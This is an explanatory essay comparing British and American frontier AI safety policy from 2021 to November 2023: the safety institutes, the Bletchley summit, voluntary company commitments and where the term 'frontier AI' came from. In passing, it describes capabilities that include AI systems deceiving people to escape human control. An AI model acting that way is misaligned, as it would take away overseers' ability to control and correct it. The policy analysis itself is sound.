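# How closely British and American frontier AI safety policy align, and who influenced whom

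## The two governments' approaches and four explanations of their likeness

Frontier AI safety policy is government policy on severe dangers from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyber-attacks, or systems that escape their operators' control. Britain and the United States both began making such policy in 2023. They described the dangers in similar words and, within days of each other, announced institutes to study them. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum to test models together.

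Britain may have copied the United States, which is a much larger power and whose companies make most of these models. Britain may also have reached its policy alone, or people working in both countries may have carried the same ideas to both governments. "Alignment" here means that the two governments' policies are similar or coordinated. AI researchers also use the word to mean making AI systems follow human intentions.

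### Frontier AI and framing

In a discussion paper for its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Its examples were the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, models that met it in 2023 stopped meeting it long ago.

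The law firm Bristows quotes another definition, from a July 2023 paper by researchers at AI companies and policy organisations. The paper defines a frontier model as one that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". This definition picks out models by the harm they could do rather than by their rank among rivals, so the two definitions can cover different models. The best model of its day might be fairly harmless, while one two years behind the best might still help someone make a weapon. The paper's definition also excludes narrow systems built for a single purpose, whereas the UK government included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities in the scope of its summit.

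A policy's framing is its choice of which risks to put first, what to call them and whom to treat as experts. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Washington think tank CSIS, shows how framings can differ. At Bletchley Park, participants discussed cyber-attacks only by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, whereas many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington worried mainly about China. On the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in which she asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an old man off his healthcare plan is not "existential for him". Meanwhile, most of the civil society groups in town met at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley.

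Harris's speech is a reason not to speak of a single "American framing". The White House, the Commerce Department and the AI companies can each prioritize different risks, so anyone who claims that Britain adopted an American framing has to specify whose.

### The two institutes

The British institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced it in October 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns and rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. It was still called the AI Security Institute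 on 30 November 2026, when it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". By 12 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

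Both institutes evaluate models and want to do so before release, while the developer can still hold a model back. Neither can require this pre-deployment testing. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the laboratories' goodwill. The American institute's remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also rests on voluntary agreements with developers.

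### What the instruments can bind anyone to do

A memorandum of understanding records what two governments intend to do. The UK Parliament's guide to procedure classes such documents as political commitments without legal force. Some states use the title for binding agreements, so the wording matters more than the title. A Council of Europe table of terminology lists "shall" and "obligations" for treaties, and "will" and "commitments" for non-binding texts. In the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the official summary of the British-American memorandum, the two institutes "intend to" carry out every activity listed, so either side could stop without breaking the law.

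Voluntary commitments are even weaker, because only one government is party to them. Starting in July 2023, AI companies promised the White House they would take certain steps on testing, security and transparency. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment, and perhaps legislation later.

Executive orders have more legal force, but over fewer people. A valid order from the President has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president undoes it, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Orders govern officials and agencies, and the Service's *Executive Orders* adds that they usually affect private persons only indirectly. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 reached somewhat further, using an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, to make developers of the largest models report to the government. The computing-power threshold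 for reporting was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order was also easy to revoke. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal it, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

None of these instruments obliges Britain to adopt an American policy, but people sometimes follow American policies by choice. In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order did not bind Elon Musk. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that he nevertheless said yes when asked whether his company SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. If Britain followed Washington, it did so in roughly this way, without any legal duty, so the evidence has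 to come from conduct.

### Four explanations

The first explanation is that Britain followed the US government. British officials would have watched the White House and the Commerce Department and matched what they did, perhaps to keep an ally close or to avoid rules that American companies would resent. If so, American measures should come first, British documents should share phrases with American official documents in particular, and, most importantly, British policy should change direction when American policy does. A British announcement that came before its American equivalent would be evidence against this explanation, but not conclusive evidence, because officials talk in private and may decide on a measure well before they announce it.

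Another explanation is that Britain took its framing from American AI companies and from the philanthropists who fund research on AI risk. CSIS reports that many in civil society at the time saw the summit's narrow scope as corporate capture of AI safety. The companies know the models best and decide who may examine them, so ministers have reason to listen to them. Funders influence policy more slowly, by paying for the researchers whom ministers later consult. If this explanation is right, company papers and grants should predate both governments' actions, and British policy should follow the companies' positions even where these differ from the White House's.

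*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) makes the fullest case that British policy was home-grown. It traces British concern about catastrophic risk to around 2012, when progress at companies like DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, began to alarm people. In 2014 the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. A House of Lords committee proposed in 2018 that Britain convene a global summit on the ethical use of AI, and a section near the end of the 2021 National AI Strategy proposed work on catastrophic risks.

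The same history also contains evidence against the view that Britain developed its approach at home. The Lords committee thought that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were more mundane. Ritchie and colleagues themselves say that until 2022 regulators and legislators attended mostly to bias, transparency and jobs. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to show how a worry among academics became ministers' policy without American prompting. If that happened, British documents on severe risk should predate their American counterparts, and later changes in policy should have domestic causes, such as an election. The view is also compatible with Britain having influenced American policy.

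Finally, a single community may have shaped both governments. The most likely candidate centres on effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good through evidence and reasoning and gives high priority to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The movement began in Oxford but draws most of its money from American technology fortunes, so it is hard to classify as either a British or an American influence. If this explanation is right, the two governments should act at about the same time, with neither consistently leading, and the same people, research papers and funders should appear in both capitals. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman wrote their paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation with roots in Oxford. On this view, members of the same community wrote the account of a British tradition,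 though that does not make the account wrong.

The table sets out what one would expect to find if each account were true.

| Evidence | Britain followed Washington | Britain borrowed from American companies and funders | Britain developed it at home | One community shaped both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The US government acts first and Britain follows after a lag | Company papers and grants precede the acts of both governments | British official work on severe risk predates American work | Both governments act at about the same time, with no steady leader |
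| Shared wording | Phrases come from American official documents | Phrases come from company publications | Shared phrases appear in British documents first | Both governments draw on the same research papers |
| Personnel and money | American officials advise or join British bodies | Company staff and grant-holders take British posts | Staff come from British institutions, on public money | The same people and funders appear in both capitals |
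| Press coverage | British papers treat American measures as the standard to match | American executives supply the warnings | British scientists and politicians lead the debate | The same few experts appear in both countries' papers |
| Joint work | Washington sets the programme and Britain adapts | It goes as far as the companies allow | Britain brings its own methods, and Americans adopt some | It starts fast, among people who already know each other |
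| British conduct after Washington changed course | Britain soon turns the same way | Britain moves with the companies | Britain keeps its course, or changes it for domestic reasons | Britain keeps its course while the same people stay in post |

Press coverage is probably the weakest evidence in the table, because newspapers in the two countries share a language and often the same agency reports, so their coverage would be similar under any of the four explanations. British conduct after January 2025 is a good test of whether Britain follows Washington now. It is a worse test of where the policy came from, because a government can borrow a policy in 2023, come to regard it as its own, and keep it after the other government has dropped it.

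DeepMind is hard to classify as British or American in nearly every row. It was founded in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. An idea that reached ministers from DeepMind in 2023 came from a company based in Britain and owned by an American one, so it is not by itself evidence for one of those accounts over the other.

### Influence, common cause and coincidence

One government influences another if the second would have acted differently, or later, had the first not acted. Two governments can also act alike because both respond to the same thing (a common cause) or because their separate reasons happen to lead to similar policies (coincidence). ChatGPT is an obvious candidate for a common cause. Ritchie and colleagues write that its arrival in late 2022 strengthened fears that Britain's light-touch approach would not be enough. It could have had the same effect in Washington.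 ChatGPT was an American product, but reacting to it is different from taking American advice. If one community shaped both governments, that community would also be a common cause.

Likeness alone cannot decide between these possibilities, and a little probability shows why. What counts is the ratio

P(likeness | influence) / P(likeness | common cause).

Broad similarity between the two governments' policies is only weak evidence that Britain copied the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that similar policies were 90% likely if Britain copied and 80% likely if both governments had simply reacted to ChatGPT. Finding them similar would then multiply the odds in favour of copying by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. An odd phrase or arbitrary threshold that appears in both countries would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of that were 30% under copying and 1% otherwise, the odds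 would rise thirtyfold. Even then, the match wouldn't show who copied whom, since both governments may have copied a third party.

The four accounts can also all be partly true. Different parts of a policy can have different origins: the worry might have come from British academics, the vocabulary from an American company, and the testing methods from work with the American institute. A single event can also fit more than one account. If an American foundation pays an Oxford researcher who then advises a British minister, American money, British expertise and a transatlantic community are all involved. It is more useful to ask what would have changed without the grant, and whether someone else would have given the same advice, than to ask which account the event fits.

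### Taking over a word and taking over a policy

Governments adopt each other's terms more easily than each other's policies. According to TechRadar, Trump's order of September 2026 defines "Super Intelligence" as the same technologies that federal law already covered under "artificial intelligence", so for now the new term doesn't change which systems the law covers. When Kyle changed "Safety" to "Security" in the British institute's name, he said that its work "won't change". Finding out whether the work did change requires looking at the institute's staff, budgets and tests, not just its name.

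The opposite mistake is to assume that two policies with the same name do the same thing. A British minister could speak of frontier AI exactly as an American company does and still decline to regulate it. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Britain did something close to this when it set up its institute and hosted its summit but refrained from regulating the development of frontier models. A shared vocabulary shows at most that the two sides read some of the same documents. To show that Britain borrowed a policy, one would have to find similar duties on similar actors, with similar consequences for those who ignore them.

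## The order of events from 2021 to November 2023

The four explanations imply different answers to who acted first. The table lists the main public events from September 2021 to the Bletchley Park summit.

| Date | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | The National AI Strategy mentions a long-term risk from "non-aligned" AI | |
| 29 March 2023 | A white paper lists existential risk among the risks to monitor | |
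| 24 April 2023 | Sunak announces a £100 million taskforce | |
| 4 May 2023 | | Harris meets four company heads at the White House |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak meets three company heads in Downing Street | |
| 7 June 2023 | Sunak, on a visit to Washington, announces a summit on AI safety | |
| 8 June 2023 | Sunak and Biden issue the Atlantic Declaration | Biden says Britain should lead |
| 18 June 2023 | The taskforce gets a chairman and turns towards safety research | |
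| July 2023 | | Companies make their first voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces the British institute | |
| 30 October 2023 | | Biden signs the executive order |
| 1 November 2023 | The summit opens | Harris speaks in London, and the commerce secretary announces the American institute |

### British concern on paper before 2023

The first British entry is a single sentence near the end of the UK government's *National AI Strategy*, in which ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work, and a "non-aligned" one would not follow human intentions.

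The next paragraph of the strategy covers dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Ministers also promised that the Office for AI, which ran AI policy at the time, would coordinate a cross-government assessment of long-term risks and look at how much technical expertise officials had. Central government would work with the security agencies to consider AI, both narrow and more general, as a "top-level security issue". The passage gives no budget or deadline for this work.

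American officials had different worries in 2021. Ritchie and colleagues recount that a commission set up at Congress's request, whose leaders included the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that America was not prepared to "defend or compete in the AI era". The commission wanted America to win the AI race and keep sensitive technology from China, so it does not seem to be a source for the British sentence about machines with the wrong goals.

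The sentence had little visible effect on British policy over the following year. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", according to Ritchie and colleagues. In the strategy, the government had promised a white paper on regulation for early 2022, but it published it more than a year late, on 29 March 2023.

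In that white paper, the UK government named existential risk from AGI and biosecurity risks from AI as examples of "high impact but low probability" risks, which a new central unit would monitor. It also warned that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". Ritchie and colleagues report that ministers thought it too early to regulate foundation models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on huge volumes of data and can be used for many tasks.

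Some people in Britain had been waiting for the government to take an interest. A researcher responding for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called the reference to existential risk encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on it. By March 2023, before any of the meetings with company heads, British officials had raised the risk in two documents and had academics willing to help. Nothing in either document suggested that the prime minister was about to make extreme risk from AI a personal cause.

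### A taskforce and two meetings

On 24 April 2023 Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Their main justification was economic growth. The press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, cites a prediction that foundation models will raise world GDP by 7% over a decade. It also promises "sovereign" British capabilities and pilot projects in public services within six months. It mentions safety repeatedly, usually as a way to get people to trust and use the technology, but does not mention extinction or weapons.

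Ten days later Vice President Harris and senior officials met the heads of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden dropped in. Biden's advisers on national security, domestic policy and the economy also attended. The group discussed transparency, how to evaluate AI systems, and how to protect them from attackers. Officials referred the companies to existing administration guidance, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The White House (2023) summary of the meeting listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but did not mention existential risk.

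On 24 May, twenty days after the White House meeting, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks ranging "from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 article, add that the executives discussed how severe existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. The House of Lords committee had also wanted a British summit in 2018, but about ethics.

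The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic attended both meetings, but extreme risk features only in the published account of the British one. This suggests that what these executives said was not enough on its own to set a government's priorities. British officials may have been more willing to listen, given what they had already written in 2021. The executives may also have raised the subject more forcefully in London, where the head of DeepMind was present and the heads of Google and Microsoft were not.

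The two documents may also differ because Sunak issued his statement jointly with the companies, whereas the White House wrote its own summary and could leave out whatever it liked. They are therefore good evidence of how each government wanted the public to see its meeting, but weaker evidence of what people said there.

### Sunak in Washington

On 7 June, two weeks after the Downing Street meeting, Sunak announced while in Washington that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety. In its press release, the UK government referred to a warning from dozens of experts the week before, which had compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons. The three executives from the Downing Street meeting had signed it.

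Sunak announced the summit the day before his first White House meeting with Biden. According to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), he wanted to persuade the president that Britain should take a leading role. He also hoped for a global AI regulator in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the international particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In public, at least, Britain announced its plan before the United States endorsed it.

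The endorsement came on 8 June in *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023), a joint text that the White House published. It is mostly an agreement about economic security, with sections on export controls, supply chains and critical minerals. AI appears in a list of important technologies and has its own paragraph between passages on data transfers and privacy technology. In that paragraph, the United States "welcomes" Sunak's plans for a summit and promises to attend "at a high level". The summit is meant to produce rapid international action on "safety and security at the frontier of this technology", including ways to evaluate and monitor risks.

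The paragraph also describes an American process to develop a "comprehensive approach" to AI that involves companies, researchers, civil society and allies. The two governments call Britain's approach "comprehensive and balanced" in the same paragraph, so the wording does not support a contrast with a narrow British approach. The Declaration's passages on AI do not set up a joint body or put a duty on any company, and they do not mention the regulator or the research centre that Sunak had hoped for. They read like polite support for a British project. If American officials shaped the project, they did so before the Declaration and out of public view.

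Biden was warmer in person, telling a press conference that the United States was looking to Britain to "lead the effort", as LBC's *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks* (2023) reported. Ten days later, British ministers announced that "as President Biden has noted", Britain was "well-placed to lead the international effort on AI safety". Biden's remark gave some authority to a claim Sunak had already made. On 24 May, a Downing Street statement had described Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion" about guardrails.

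By 12 June Sunak's ambition had grown. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) previewed a speech to London Tech Week in which he would offer Britain as both the intellectual and the geographical home of AI regulation. The offer was odd because his government had argued, in a white paper less than three months old, against regulating the most advanced models for the time being.

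### From adoption to safety research

The taskforce also changed direction that month. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chairman. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, describes safety research in the run-up to the summit as "a key focus". The release of 24 April had proposed spending the money on infrastructure and public service procurement. AI companies had also promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models.

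Ministers had already said in April that they would name a chairman in the summer, so the meeting with the companies did not create the vacancy. Donelan had also said then that the taskforce would prioritise "safety and reliability", and the June release still contained plenty about growth. But the emphasis had moved a long way, and the companies' promise of access gave the taskforce work it could not have done alone.

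In July 2023 the White House obtained its first voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 24 August the British government announced the place and month of its summit in *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023). A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website records that the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. It also lists the summit's objectives, among them agreeing what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer and finding areas for joint research.

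### Sunak's speech and the British institute

Sunak set out his case in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, six days before the summit. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023), written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, summarises the speech. Sunak began with the opportunities, then listed the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also raised the possibility that a superintelligence could cause human extinction, but advised people not to be alarmed yet. He announced the AI Safety Institute, proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change, and promised £2.5 billion for computing power.

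According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak said that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but he did not promise a law and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and Sunak's representative for the summit, used the same homework metaphor in *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House. Clifford complained that the private sector had dominated AI more than any other strategic technology of the past 200 years, and said that this had to change. But for evidence of the danger, he quoted the head of an AI company, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had told the US Senate that powerful AI systems "could be misused on a grand scale".

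In his article, Clifford took the warning from an American executive and concluded that governments should check the executive's work, so "captured by the companies" is too simple a description of the British position. The article does not prove independence either, because a company could accept that conclusion more easily than a licensing law.

The new institute grew out of the taskforce, so it started with money and some staff. In February 2024, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* described it as the first government-backed organisation of its kind in the world.

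### The American announcements

Gill noted at the time that Harris did not confirm she would attend the summit until the day of Sunak's speech. This was more than four months after the Atlantic Declaration had promised high-level attendance. Biden signed his executive order on 30 October. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the order spanned the US government and covered discrimination, privacy and AI's effect on workers, as well as reports on the most advanced models.

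On 1 November, while delegates met at Bletchley Park, Harris gave the embassy speech in which she widened the meaning of "existential" to cover present-day harms. The same day, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told the summit that the United States would set up its own AI safety institute.

Many people thought the Americans had upstaged Britain. Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) concluded that Washington was unwilling to cede much of a leadership role to Britain. It reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention, and quoted Raimondo as saying "we will compete as nations". Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive.

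Officials on both sides denied any tension. A British official told Bloomberg that the US government had told Britain about its planned institute months earlier, and that the two governments had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the announcements. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development".

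Officials have an obvious reason to say such things after an awkward week, but the British official's account is specific, and it fits the following year's cooperation better than pure rivalry does. There may still have been some rivalry, since governments can agree on a timetable and compete for headlines. Britain announced its institute six days before the United States did, but if the account is true, both governments had known about the American plan for months. In that case, the order of the announcements is almost no evidence of who had the idea.

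Bloomberg also noted that British AI firms had attracted $4.4 billion of investment in the previous year, less than a tenth of the American figure. It took Sunak's wish for Biden's backing in June as a sign that Britain was the junior partner. That is a fair description of the relationship, but Britain could still have proposed the plan it wanted America to support.

### Did the summit push Washington?

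Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day of the summit, thought the influence ran from London to Washington. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he objected to reports that the United States had "upstaged" the summit with its order. In his view, a more optimistic country might have seen a smaller power's initiative acting as a "forcing function" on a superpower.

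Martin argues that bureaucracies need deadlines and that a summit supplies one. This makes it plausible that the summit influenced the date of the American order. The summit is a less plausible source of the sections on workers and discrimination, because the White House had been talking about jobs and civil rights since at least May. Martin offers no evidence about how the order was drafted, and as a former British official he may have been inclined to credit British influence.

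Gill was less flattering in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*. He credited the summit with several real results, including an agreement on testing models and a promise of further summits. But he thought America's "assertive positioning" beforehand could have made Britain look lightweight, and that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" its hopes of global leadership. He suspected British influence had already peaked, because the leading companies were mostly American and voluntary arrangements could soon give way to American and European rules.

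The summit's agenda was less extreme than the publicity around it. According to CSIS, it covered misuse, unexpected capabilities, loss of control over AI systems, and AI's effects on society, including bias and unemployment. The delegates regarded the systems of the day as "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential risk. British officials defended the focus on frontier models by saying that other international forums, such as the G7 and the OECD, already dealt with other parts of AI policy. If that was their real reason, the narrower British agenda was partly a division of labour, and is weaker evidence of what Sunak's government believed than critics assumed.

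Martin nevertheless thought that Sunak struggled to combine talk of a remote existential threat with practical measures and enthusiasm for the technology, while Harris did it "a little more deftly". She did not dismiss existential risk entirely, but left her listeners sure that the US government was concentrating on practical problems.

The invitation to China is further evidence that Britain was not simply copying America. Some Conservatives opposed it, and it was in tension with American worries about China, but according to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's team believed that an agreement without China would mean far less. Martin says that Sunak "presumably" obtained American consent before inviting Beijing, which is a sensible guess. If he is right, Britain made the decision, but America could have blocked it.

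### Testing the explanations against the dates

The order of events does not fit well with the idea that Britain followed the US government. The White House met company heads first, and a British official planning the Downing Street meeting could well have had the American one in mind. But a government copying the White House in May 2023 would have talked about civil rights, privacy and jobs, whereas Sunak's government gave much more prominence to extreme risk. It also proposed a summit that Washington had not proposed, and announced its institute before the US announced one. The United States did move first on legal duties, but Britain did not follow. Bloomberg reported during the summit that the AI minister, Jonathan Berry, planned no AI legislation for the coming parliamentary session.

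The timing fits company influence better. Within 25 days of meeting three company heads, Sunak had announced a summit of the kind they reportedly suggested and had turned his taskforce towards safety research. But two weeks is very little time to conceive a global summit and get American support for it in a joint declaration, so some of the planning probably began before the meeting on 24 May. Sunak may even have met the executives because he was already changing his mind, in which case they would have encouraged a policy that was coming anyway. Settling this would require the invitations, briefing notes and drafts from April and May.

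British concern about extreme risk predates all these meetings, so officials already knew the subject when the executives raised it. That concern alone cannot explain the change in 2023, because it had appeared in government documents since 2021 without leading to a summit or a research programme. In the spring of 2023, the subject moved from the end of a strategy to the centre of the prime minister's agenda. Possible causes include ChatGPT, the experts' public warnings and the executives' visit.

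Sunak's domestic political needs are another possible explanation. Gill suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy, though Gill also thought that he sincerely believed in the cause. Ritchie and colleagues mention his extensive connections in Silicon Valley and his search for economic growth. Given those connections and the approaching election, Sunak might have reacted to ChatGPT in much the same way even if the executives had not visited him.

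Britain and the United States announced their institutes within a week of each other. One would expect this if a single community had shaped both governments, but also if British and American officials had simply talked to each other over the summer, as the British official said they did. The dates cannot show which explanation is right. It would be more informative to know who wrote the plans and where they had worked before.

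## The wording of British and American documents compared

Unlike the order of events, wording can sometimes show whether British officials had read American documents before writing their own, especially where both governments use the same unusual phrase.

### "Frontier AI" before the summer of 2023

"Frontier" has long described advanced research. In Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, found a 1955 example about guided missiles in the Oxford English Dictionary. She then searched Nexis, a news database, for "frontier AI". Many results were irrelevant, such as articles calling AI the next or final frontier. The phrase itself began to appear around 2018, often in Chinese news. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that China's science minister wanted to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later,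 *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading on "frontier AI research such as deep learning".

Nerlich also searched Scopus, a database of academic articles, and found only nine that used the phrase. The earliest, from 2019, was by Chinese researchers writing about medicine. In these early examples "frontier AI" just means new AI, without suggesting a class of especially dangerous systems. News and journal databases would miss company blogs, unpublished drafts and conversation, so AI researchers may have used the phrase earlier.

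### A name for dangerous models

British ministers were using the word "frontier" in something like its present sense by June 2023. When Sunak announced his summit, the government said it would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", according to Inquirer Technology's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

The best-known paper on the subject came out a month later, on 6 July. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined "what we term 'frontier AI' models" by the harm they could do. Such a model might help a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, produce disinformation tailored to each reader, enable a catastrophic cyber-attack, or deceive people to escape human control. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any model then in use had reached this point, but they thought the next generation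 might.

"Frontier AI Regulation" gave three reasons for regulating frontier models separately. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Safeguards on a released model often fail. And a model is very expensive to train but much cheaper to run, so a thief who steals one gets its abilities without paying for the training. The paper proposed safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report to regulators, and a way to enforce the standards, perhaps through licences. It argued that companies' self-regulation would probably not be enough, and named the United States and Britain as possible "natural leaders" in introducing such rules.

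Four days later, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, who had helped write the paper, summarised it for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their summary, *Frontier AI Regulation*, changed the definition slightly, describing capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". In September, when the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, it used this definition to explain the new name. As quoted by Making Science Public, the summary and the government's text are identical for twenty words in a row. The full paper has "pose severe risks to" where the other two have "severely threaten", so the government almost certainly took its wording from the summary or from something that copied it.

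The summary also raised the question of how the authors' scheme would fit in with the British taskforce, which adopted their wording two months later.

### A definition closer to the companies'

By late October, Britain had switched to the definition in its summit discussion paper, which covers models that match or exceed the best of the day. This is close to the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had set up on 26 July. The Forum's definition covers models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", and both definitions include the phrase "can perform a wide variety of tasks".

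British officials had a practical reason to make the change, whatever text they were working from. The September definition requires someone to judge how dangerous a model might be before deciding whether it counts as frontier AI. Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out this difficulty themselves, and some of them preferred to define the frontier by how new and broad a model's capabilities were.

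The British definition adds "match" to the companies' "exceed", so it also covers the best models already on the market. The American voluntary commitments, where they refer to particular models, cover only those more powerful than any model released by July 2023, a group that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore leave GPT-4 out of its American promises about new models, even though the British government counted it as frontier AI.

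### Did OpenAI coin the term?

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, a British academic who works on responsible innovation, complained that the government had let the AI industry set the summit's agenda, and claimed as part of his evidence that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked for his source. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", and he understood that people had used the term earlier.

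Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about the authors. Four of the 24 listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Nerlich's examples from 2018 show that OpenAI didn't invent the phrase, but OpenAI helped give it its newer meaning. GovAI's *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* names two lead authors, one from the Centre and one from OpenAI, and OpenAI published the paper on its website.

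Stilgoe's larger complaint does not depend on who coined the term, because an industry can shape a government's agenda with a phrase that somebody else invented. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager accepted that readers might suspect a paper partly written by company employees of favouring companies, and called the suspicion "healthy". However, the paper recommended enforceable standards and possibly licences, which would have restricted those companies. Licensing can also benefit large companies by keeping out smaller rivals, and the paper warned that a licensing scheme could concentrate power. The recommendation is therefore some evidence, though not conclusive, that the paper was not simply lobbying.

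### The voluntary commitments and the British processes

The clearest British borrowing from an American official document is in a paper published five days before the summit, though readers can see it only by comparing two lists.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments that seven companies made that July. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, describes nine processes that a company might include in its safety policy.

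Both lists include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. Both also include protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's permission.

| American commitment, July 2023 | British process, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1. Internal and external red-teaming | 2. Model evaluations and red teaming |
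| 2. Sharing information about risks among companies and governments | 3. Model reporting and information sharing |
| 3. Cybersecurity and protection of unreleased weights | 4. Security controls, including securing model weights |
| 4. Rewards for outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities |
| 5. Ways to tell whether audio or images are AI-generated | 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material |
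| 6. Public reports on capabilities and limitations | 3. Model reporting and information sharing |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI |
| 8. Using frontier AI on society's greatest challenges | None |
| None | 1. Responsible capability scaling |
| None | 8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse |
| None | 9. Data input controls and audits |

Six of the nine British processes correspond to seven of the eight American commitments, because the British government combined information sharing and public reporting in one process. Otherwise, the shared items are in the same order. The only American commitment without a matching British process is the promise to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The British processes with no separate American commitment are capability scaling, misuse monitoring and controls on training data.

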